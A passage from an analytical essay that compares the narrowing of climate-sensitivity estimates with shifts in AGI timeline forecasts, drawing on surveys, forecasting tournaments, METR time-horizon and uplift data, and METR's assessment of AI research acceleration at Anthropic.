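| Without any past climates | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |
| All three lines, with a different prior | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |

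Evidence from historical warming did the most to raise the bottom of the range, and evidence from past climates did the most to lower the top. Without the evidence from past climates, the upper end of the 90% range would have been 6.4°C instead of 4.7°C.

The choice of prior mattered about as much as a whole line of evidence. In the main calculation, the team treated all strengths of each feedback as equally probable beforehand, which makes all values of L equally probable too. This favours low sensitivities. If F is 4, sensitivities of 2 to 4°C correspond to values of L between 1 and 2, while sensitivities of 4 to 8°C correspond to values between 0.5 and 1, so the lower band starts with twice the probability of the upper one. If all sensitivities up to 20°C are equally probable beforehand instead, the upper band starts with twice the probability of the lower one, and the final 66% range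 becomes 2.8 to 4.5°C.

Sherwood and colleagues preferred the first prior because the second, which treats all sensitivities as equally probable, implies that the feedbacks tend to offset one another. Learning about snow and ice would then change one's estimate of the cloud feedback even without any evidence about clouds, which is odd. This is a good argument, but they still counted the second prior as a reasonable alternative.

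Their wider range of 2.3 to 4.5°C covers the 66% ranges from all the tests they considered plausible. In these tests, they changed the prior or removed the evidence from historical warming, past warm periods or past cold periods. They left out the test that removed process evidence, since that would mean throwing out much of what scientists know about the physics of the climate. Without process evidence and with the second prior, the 66% range is 2.8 to 5.2°C, which extends above their wider range.

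The wider range has the same upper end as the Charney panel's 1979 range, so the most secure narrowing was at the lower end. The chance of a sensitivity below 2°C was less than 5% in all the plausible tests. The chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C was 7% in the main calculation and as high as 18% in the tests.

### Storylines for very low and very high sensitivity

Probabilities like these depend on many judgements that a reader cannot easily check. The team therefore also used storylines, which Bjorn Stevens and colleagues had proposed in 2016. A storyline lists everything that would have to be true for an extreme value to fit the evidence. Readers can judge how believable the storyline is without accepting anyone's prior.

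| Evidence | For a sensitivity of about 1.5°C or less | For a sensitivity above 4.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| Processes | Some type of cloud strongly reduces warming, although satellites and detailed simulations show no sign of this | Clouds amplify warming more than satellites and simulations suggest |
| Historical warming | Aerosols have hardly cooled the planet, or their cooling is at most moderate and the oceans will go on warming very unevenly | Aerosols have cooled the planet about as much as is plausible, or the pattern of ocean warming has held back a great deal of warming |
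| Past climates | The ice age was less cold and the Pliocene less warm than the records indicate, or sensitivity is very different in warm climates and the causes of past changes were stronger than estimated | Dust and ice sheets cooled the ice age much less than expected, or feedbacks were much weaker in that cold climate than they are now |

For a storyline to be true, everything in its column has to hold at once. The low storyline requires several kinds of observation to be wrong, mostly for unrelated reasons. The high one is easier to believe, because much of it only requires uncertain quantities to lie near the edge of their accepted ranges. The asymmetry Roe and Baker described in how feedbacks affect sensitivity also makes the high storyline more plausible.

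### The IPCC's range of 2021

In 2021 the IPCC raised the lower end of its likely range by 1°C. The new range was 2.5 to 4.0°C, as Karlsen (2023) reports in a post on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog. The best estimate was 3°C, and the very likely range, meaning at least a 90% chance, was 2 to 5°C.

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report considered much the same lines of evidence as Sherwood and colleagues and cited their assessment more than twenty times in the relevant chapter. It combined the lines by expert judgement, without running a formal calculation of its own. Sherwood and Forest say that it "approximately adopted" the 2020 range. Because the two ranges are not independent, their close agreement adds little to the case for either.

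The IPCC also stopped relying on the spread of sensitivities among climate models. That spread had grown from 2.1–4.7°C in the previous generation of models to 1.8–5.6°C in the newest. If the IPCC had still taken its range mainly from models, it would probably have had to widen that range.

### Challenges from below and above

Nicholas Lewis's 2022 study made the largest revision of the later studies that Sherwood and Forest reviewed. Lewis used the same basic equations and got a median of 2.16°C and a 66% range of 1.75 to 2.7°C, which barely overlaps with the original range.

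Lewis changed both the statistical method and the inputs. The statistical changes were a different way of calculating likelihoods and a prior computed mathematically to influence the result as little as possible. With the original inputs, these statistical changes raised the median slightly, to 3.23°C. The lower result came entirely from the changes to the inputs.

Sherwood and Forest replied that the supposed errors were differences of opinion about method and had little effect on the outcome. They attributed the low result to selective use of evidence. In their view, Lewis had rejected the possibility of a large pattern effect, which new studies continued to support, and had reduced the estimate of aerosol cooling, which allowed him to conclude that the historical record rules out a high sensitivity. Lewis (2025), in *Comment on “Opinion”*, answered that the 2022 study had not ruled out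 a high sensitivity on historical evidence, and that it had found and corrected real errors.

Lewis has a point about aerosols. In the 2022 study's breakdown, the aerosol revision came last and made almost no difference to the median. The largest reduction, of nearly 0.6°C, came from changes to the treatment of carbon dioxide and updated estimates of other influences on the climate.

One technical disagreement concerns F, the heat that a doubling of carbon dioxide holds back. Sherwood and colleagues knew that their value for F did not quite match the way L is calculated from 150-year model simulations. If all their evidence on feedbacks had come from models, the mismatch would have made their sensitivity estimate about 15% too high. Much of it came from other sources, so they estimated that the actual effect was below 5% and ignored it. Lewis thought the full correction should apply to both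 the process and the historical evidence.

Still, every group of revisions that Lewis made either lowered the median or left it about the same. Sherwood and Forest object that studies of this kind choose one plausible method or data set where several are available, and so get too narrow a range. They recommend averaging over the alternatives. Their objection to a 66% range less than 1°C wide is reasonable, even if some of the individual revisions are right.

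James Hansen, whose early models the Charney panel had used, argues for a higher sensitivity. In 2025 he and his colleagues put it at about 4.5°C. They thought aerosols had cooled the planet more than the IPCC estimated, and that recent warming was partly due to cleaner shipping fuel, which removed some of this cooling. Strong aerosol cooling is one of the conditions in the high storyline above. If they are right about it, the historical record easily fits a high sensitivity, but the evidence from clouds and the ice age would still need an explanation.

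### Satellites and past climates since 2020

Satellites measure the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the heat the planet absorbs and the heat it loses. In 2025 Gunnar Myhre and colleagues reported that climate models with low sensitivity fail to reproduce the recent growth in this imbalance, which counts against results like Lewis's. But the growth also depends on how quickly aerosols have declined, so it is hard to estimate sensitivity from it.

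Sherwood and Forest had made a similar point the year before, writing that the present imbalance is already well known and that measuring it more accurately would help very little by itself. To estimate sensitivity from the imbalance, scientists also need to know the total heating from greenhouse gases, aerosols and everything else relative to the preindustrial atmosphere, which almost nobody observed. The errors in that total are much larger than the errors in the satellite data.

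Evidence from past climates has been more useful. Sherwood and Forest describe a climate model with a very high sensitivity that produced far larger changes in past climates than the geological evidence allows. An improved version, with a sensitivity of 4°C, matched that evidence well. The 2020 assessment corrected the historical record for the pattern of warming but not the evidence from past climates, because reliable maps of their temperatures did not exist. Vincent Cooper and colleagues made that correction for the ice age in 2024. When they combined the corrected ice age estimate with the other evidence, the 66% range fell to 2.4 to 3.5°C.

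The narrower range has roughly held so far. Sherwood and Forest concluded in 2024 that the 2020 and 2021 distributions were still approximately valid, and that later studies reporting narrower ones had left out important sources of error. Steven Sherwood led the 2020 assessment, so he is not a neutral judge, but the main challengers do not agree on a replacement. Lewis's best estimate is below the 2020 range, Hansen's is above it, and Cooper's is inside it. Marvel and Webb, who both worked on the 2020 assessment, are more cautious about how much was gained. In *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (2025), they describe the estimated range as still large, despite advances in combining evidence.

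### How much was due to combination

Sherwood and Forest credit the narrower range partly to new evidence and partly to the new approach. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed.

In 2007 Roe and Baker used a standard deviation of 0.13 for the feedback factor. The process evidence of 2020 gives about 0.14 (the standard deviation of 0.44 divided by 3.2). By this measure, thirteen years of research on feedbacks had not reduced the uncertainty, although the 2020 estimate had a much better basis. The comparison is a little unfair, because the earlier figure covers only the differences between climate models, while the later one also covers errors the models might share.

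Combining the lines of evidence did reduce the uncertainty. If F is 4, the 66% range from process evidence alone corresponds to values of L between about 0.87 and 1.74. With all the evidence included, the range is about 1.03 to 1.54, which is about 59% as wide. Three equally good and fully independent estimates would have narrowed the range to 58% of its original width. The real lines of evidence were neither equally good nor fully independent, so the match is partly luck, but the improvement is about what one would expect from combining three largely separate sources.

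Better process knowledge still made a large difference, because without it there would have been only two lines of evidence to combine. Earlier studies had mostly included knowledge of feedbacks through the sensitivities of climate models or a prior based on expert opinion, and neither was clearly independent of the historical record. By 2020, observations and cloud simulations were good enough for process evidence to be used as a separate line. Process evidence also made the answer less dependent on the prior. Switching to the second prior raised the top of the 66% range by 0.6°C with process evidence included, compared with 1.1°C without it.

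## Has disagreement over AGI dates shrunk?

It is easy to check that the climate range narrowed, because the old and new figures describe nearly the same quantity in degrees. AGI forecasts are harder to compare over time because forecasters change milestones from one year to the next, and because most published figures are group medians, which don't show how much the group's members disagree.

Forecast dates for AGI have moved much closer to the present. The gaps between forecasters have mostly shrunk when measured in years, but some of the best-documented gaps have grown when measured as ratios of waiting times or as differences in the probability of AGI within a few years.

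### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2016 the pooled forecast gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. In 2022 the date was 2060, according to a passage from the survey paper that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI Impacts Survey*. In 2023 it was 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which AI Impacts points out were only fourteen months apart and had mostly identical questions.

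The pooled date for full automation of labour also moved, from 2164 to 2116. It helps to turn these dates into waiting times, counted from the year of each survey:

| Milestone | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Fall in waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2060 (38 years) | 2047 (24 years) | 37% |
| Full automation of labour | 2164 (142 years) | 2116 (93 years) | 35% |
| Gap between the two dates | 104 years | 69 years | |
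| Ratio of the two waits | 3.7 | 3.9 | |

The forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence and full automation moved 35 years closer together, but full automation was still almost four times as far off. When people cut all their forecast waiting times by the same proportion, the gaps between them in years also shrink, even though the ratios stay the same.

We can learn less from the surveys about disagreement among the researchers themselves. About 700 people who had published at two venues took part in 2022. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people from six venues, so this was not the same group. Answers about high-level machine intelligence ranged widely in both years. The pooled date moved a long way, but there was no clear sign that the researchers had come to agree.

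A newer figure should be available by now. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, the survey's leader said that results from the 2024 round were coming soon, but in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

The headline years also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's points and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that both steps require judgement. That judgement matters most for late dates such as 2116, where a curve may extend well beyond the years the respondent considered.

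### How the wording moves the dates

AI Impacts asks about each milestone in two ways. Some respondents are given a probability, such as 50%, and name a year, while others are given a year and name a probability. A person with a settled distribution in mind would give consistent answers to both, but according to Sarma and colleagues, framing alone can shift the estimates by ten to fifteen years. That is about as large as the jump between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Framing could easily explain a gap of that size between two surveys that word their questions differently, but it cannot explain this jump, because the questions hardly changed.

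The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 shows how much one group's answers can vary. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it for four months with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitics. Participants forecast several milestones that people might call AGI, and some answered a survey on the subject after the tournament. Hadshar (2023) collected the results in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Each figure is the median among those who answered the question.

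| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which one AI system is as likely as not to have passed four set tests | 2060 | 2046 |
| Chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2050 that AGI exists | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |
| Chance by 2070 that cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or has transformed the economy as much (asked afterwards) | 13% | 25% |
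| Chance by 2070 of a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15% (asked afterwards) | 3.8% | 16% |

The superforecasters gave an even chance of "advanced AI" by 2060 but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Part of the difference is reasonable, because an AI could pass all four tests for "advanced AI" and still be unable to replace most workers. The tests were a two-hour conversation with a judge trying to identify the machine, questions from many fields, interview-level programming problems, and learning an old Atari game within 100 hours of play.

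Other differences are harder to defend. In the follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median chance of 15% growth in some year before 2100 was 3%, lower than their 3.8% for the same growth before 2070. About 36% of the experts rated AGI by 2070 at least 50% likely, but 61% agreed that AGI would arise within fifty years, or by the end of 2072. Two extra years cannot account for that difference. Many of these people probably had no firm date in mind and worked one out a little differently each time they were asked.

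The tournament also measured disagreement directly, which is rare. For the four-test milestone, the spread of the superforecasters' individual medians fell by 38% over the four months, while the spread among AI specialists rose by 35%. But only nine specialists answered, so one or two people could have caused the rise. Both groups were also very uncertain. The typical superforecaster's 90% interval spanned 85 years, from 2035 to 2120, while the superforecasters' median and the experts' were 14 years apart.

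### Metaculus and the choice of forecasters

Metaculus is a public website that pools its users' forecasts. In October 2022, as the tournament closed, its users gave an even chance of a weak form of AGI by 2028 and of a stronger form by 2040. By Hadshar's account, the tournament's four tests were harder than the weak form and easier than the stronger one. The superforecasters' date of 2060 was therefore at least twenty years later than the Metaculus date for a comparable milestone.

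The site's average forecast has since moved further than any survey's. In the Forethought article quoted earlier, Toby Ord reproduces a chart in which the expected wait fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. This strongly suggests that opinion shifted, but it is only weak evidence that people converged, because anyone can join or leave the site and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to take part.

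Estimates depend on who answers, even among people with good forecasting records. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters with a particular interest in AI, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. Less than three months earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had given a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by then. The definitions differ, and ChatGPT appeared between the two forecasts, but a thirtyfold difference probably also reflects who was in each group. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in a 2025 survey anyone could take, the median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. That is 17 years earlier than the researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence, although their milestone also includes physical tasks.

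### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel lets us follow the same people over time. In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The question was more complicated than asking when AGI will arrive, though press reports could easily present 2050 as the year experts expect it.

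It first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming that it did. The date of 2050 therefore leaves out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. To include it, multiply by 0.8. The chance by 2050 becomes 40% and the chance by 2065 becomes 60%, so an even chance falls at around 2057. (This is approximate, because it combines the medians of two separate answers.)

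The question is also about the panellists' opinions. They could disagree about whether a system meets the definition, or take years to agree that it does. Ord compares the approach to AGI with hikers climbing into a cloud, who can't say exactly when they entered it, and mentions an early 2026 article in Nature arguing that existing AI already counts as AGI. The forecast may therefore be somewhat later than the panellists' own dates for the technology.

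A similar question in the first wave caused the institute more trouble. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would then choose each as the best match. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. A reader objected that this misreported the result, because the question had asked for vote shares. A panellist who is certain that 30% of colleagues will choose the rapid scenario and 70% the moderate one should answer 30% for the rapid scenario, despite seeing no chance that it will win the vote.

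The objection was right, and in December 2025 the institute reworded its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Critics also complained that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress, including AI that could do about half of freelance software jobs that take around eight hours. One co-author, not speaking for the institute, replied that "best matching" would also cover slower outcomes. The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids the first problem because it asks for the probability of a majority.

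The panel has not yet published two rounds of AGI date forecasts that used the same wording. It has repeated a question about how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the mean forecast among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups roughly halved. The public's mean rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, so the gap between the public and the experts widened.

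The dates also suggest that experts and superforecasters have converged. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'. In 2026, their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. The milestones and the experts were different in the two years, and many of the 2022 experts specialised in other risks, such as nuclear war. Still, a change this large probably reflects real movement by the superforecasters.

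### Four forecasters who changed their dates

Following the same individuals over time avoids the problem of changing samples. In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil and Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but Ord points out that their distributions had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal.

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. His median for the remote-jobs milestone was once 2027. In April 2025 he and his co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Many readers took the title as a prediction, so the authors later added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to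 2028 while they were writing, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. At the end of 2025, a new model from the AI Futures Project put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Kokotajlo's dates then moved earlier, and by November 2026 he thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027.

**Ege Erdil** has moved his automation date earlier, from 2045 for remote work to 2040 for what Patel calls "full automation". If "full automation" includes physical work as well, he has moved by more than five years. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a second-hand source, reports that Erdil expected 30 to 35 years or more before AI drives substantial economic growth, while his colleague Matthew Barnett expected 10 to 15. Erdil's forecast there is about the economy, so it does not belong in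 the same series as his automation dates.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra forecast an even chance that transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, would arrive by 2050. In 2022, she moved that date to 2040. Her expected wait fell from 30 years to 18, and only two years of that drop came from the passage of time.

Dwarkesh Patel once gave 2032 as his median date for AI that learns on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar work. Early in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. That November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly within a year. Rapid progress in mathematics was an important reason for this forecast.

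Between 2023 and early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his AGI forecast later and Erdil moved his earlier, which narrowed the gap between them. Later in 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast earlier again.

### "Long" timelines have become short

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner described the larger shift towards earlier dates in her essay *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Before ChatGPT, as Ord summarises her argument, people with short timelines expected advanced AI in 10 to 20 years and wanted to start preparing because preparation is slow. People with long timelines saw no sign that it would arrive within 30 years and thought it might not arrive this century. The short camp now includes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Many firm believers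 in long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, the same range the short camp gave before ChatGPT.

Measured in years, the disagreement has shrunk, but some of that was bound to happen. Someone who expects AGI in 40 years can bring the date forward by 25, but someone who expects it in 10 can bring it forward by 10 at most. If both take new evidence seriously, the gap between them will usually shrink. Toner's observation also fits the best-known participants in the debate better than it fits experts in general. The panel's median expert still gave a 25% chance that AGI, if it came this century, would arrive after 2065.

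### Three ways to measure the gap

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have forecast the same milestone, the Automated Coder, several times. The first two rows below come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the third comes from the August update by Lifland and colleagues.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Gap | Lifland's wait divided by Kokotajlo's |
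|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | about 2¼ years | 1.6 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | about 2 years | 1.9 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | just over 2 years | 2.7 |

In years, the disagreement hardly changed. As a ratio, it grew considerably, because the same two-year gap is a much larger share of a short wait than of a long one. The ratio is the better guide to how differently two people see the pace of progress: in August, Lifland expected the remaining work to take almost three times as long as Kokotajlo did. (The comparison is slightly uneven, because until August the forecasters had not settled whether to allow for a deliberate slowdown.)

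In November the two did converge. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all expected, in their new forecast, a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They work together with a shared model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. But Mowshowitz (2026), an outside reader of the same report, came close to their view. *Quickly, There's No Time* put the chance of such an AI in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and complained that many people were only now making changes they should have made months earlier.

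Kokotajlo and Erdil are much further apart. Kokotajlo's median is for AI that matches top experts at cognitive tasks, and Erdil's is for full automation, a slightly different milestone, so the first two rows below are rough. Their November figures are based on an assumed median of the end of 2027 for Kokotajlo.

| Measure | Earlier forecasts | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between medians | 15 years (2030 and 2045) | about 12 years |
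| Erdil's wait divided by Kokotajlo's | about 5 | about 12 |
| Difference in the chance of AI better than top human experts before 2029 | at most 28 percentage points | about 30 points or more |

The last row needs explaining because Erdil's earlier probability is not in the record. Kokotajlo's older distribution put the chance of such AI by January 2029 at 28%, and Erdil's probability cannot have been below zero, so they were at most 28 points apart. In November, Kokotajlo's figure was above 50% and Erdil's was about 20%, a gap of roughly 30 points or more. In the interview itself, Erdil said 10 to 20% over the next three years, which would make the gap larger still.

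Kokotajlo's and Erdil's medians are three years closer than before, but their probabilities are further apart. For anything that has to be ready before 2029, the probabilities matter more. The gap in probability widened even though both moved towards earlier dates, as happened with Ana and Ben in the invented example.

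## The case that AGI is a few years away

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Patel and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expect AGI soon for broadly the same reason. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially for years. If that growth continues, AI will soon do nearly all the programming at the leading AI companies, and not long afterwards most of their research. Progress would then speed up, and AI would gain the abilities it still lacks much sooner than past trends suggest. On this view, AI in 2026 only has to be close to matching people at AI research, not at everything.

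### METR's time horizon

Much of the evidence for steady growth comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on mostly software tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a logistic curve relating its chance of success on a task to how long the task takes skilled people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

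Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time the task gets twice as long. (The real slope varies.) A model with a 12-hour horizon then has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task, a 33% chance with a 24-hour task and an 80% chance with a 3-hour task, so its "80% time horizon" is three hours. These lengths are how long the tasks take humans. They measure difficulty, and the model may take much more or less time.

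The 2025 paper found that the best models of the day had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 METR revised its task set, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the revision, calculated that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold a year before 2024. The post also predicted that growth would slow from 2026 or 2027, once companies were already using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

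Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought that guess was much too low, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

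The 12-hour figure is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set contained few tasks that long, and METR had often estimated the human time for them instead of measuring it. The top of the interval is about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. So from about 12 hours upwards, the task set could hardly distinguish a model from its successor a year later.

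METR responded in November with a new set that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, acknowledge in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

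Measures other than the time horizon have also sped up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted several curves to each of four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. One of the three was METR's time horizon, so this evidence overlaps with METR's.

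### The uplift model

To turn a time horizon into a date, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. The AI Futures Project reported in April that Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of this horizon in early 2026 from three years to one year (at 80% reliability) because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August the project doubted whether any finite horizon was the right threshold.

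It now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at an AI company. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the project assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. The time until an Automated Coder arrives is then

time = doubling time × log2((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a target of 20x and a doubling time of 5 months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or 4.25 doublings. That comes to about 21 months, or May 2028. Other inputs give quite different answers:

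| Present uplift | Target uplift | Doubling time | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 21.2 |
| 1.04x | 20x | 5 months | 44.5 |
| 1.2x | 20x | 5 months | 32.8 |
| 4x | 20x | 5 months | 13.3 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 24.8 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | 14.9 |

In August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, six months earlier than the formula's date. The project's full model lets the doubling time shorten as AI takes over more of the coding and speeds up research. Two other methods, based on time horizons and revenue, gave similar dates.

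None of the three inputs was measured directly. For the present uplift, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. That figure is the low end of the 1.04x to 1.2x uplift found in a METR study of software developers. METR thought this range too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The highest figure was 4x, the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for AI research work as a whole. Kokotajlo settled on 2x.

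The doubling time depends heavily on staff surveys. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x the following April. The excess over 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one every two months. The April figure was for Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. The two surveys are also hard to compare, because the earlier figure is a median among staff selected from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean.

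The full model gives 32x for the target. The project lowered this to 20x because an AI could take over coding even if it did some tasks less efficiently than people.

There are good reasons to distrust what staff report about their own productivity. Taken literally, 4x would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as having its technical staff work four hours for every hour they work now. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this very unlikely. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's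 staff survey provided little evidence about the risk, because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

Records of work don't rely on self-reports, but they have other problems. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' output if the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is a large one.

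METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a randomised pilot, which is better evidence than people's impressions of their own speed. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. The pilot covers one task and compares two models with each other, so it does not show how much either one adds to unaided work. But it suggests that newer models make a real difference to research.

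A pessimistic present uplift of 1.04x moves the date for an Automated Coder only to about May 2030. The date moves well into the 2030s only if the doubling time is also longer. With 1.04x and a doubling every 10 months, the formula gives 89 months, or early 2034. The doubling time is therefore the input most worth checking, and it also depends most on the surveys.

### AI research at Anthropic

The uplift model covers only coding. The argument's next step is that AI will speed up AI research, and in November METR published the most direct evidence so far that this has begun. Its staff spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying Anthropic from the inside, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

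METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures progress mainly with an index that combines many test results into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that. METR estimated that growth had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference might arise because the data understate Anthropic's earlier progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

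METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. It estimated that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this a guess. It thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

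If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecast. The same calculation with METR's estimate for all developers gives only about 1.3, which is at the top of the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). So whether METR's findings should surprise a well-informed forecaster depends a good deal on which METR estimate they use.

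Outsiders can't easily settle the question because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included METR's evidence about training compute and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which of them depended on redacted evidence. It said that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

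Karthik Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, later offered a different explanation for the acceleration in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but companies also use computing power for experiments. Tadepalli thinks growth in experiments is a likely cause. If so, AI's share would be smaller than 80%, and further progress would depend more on how many chips a company can buy.

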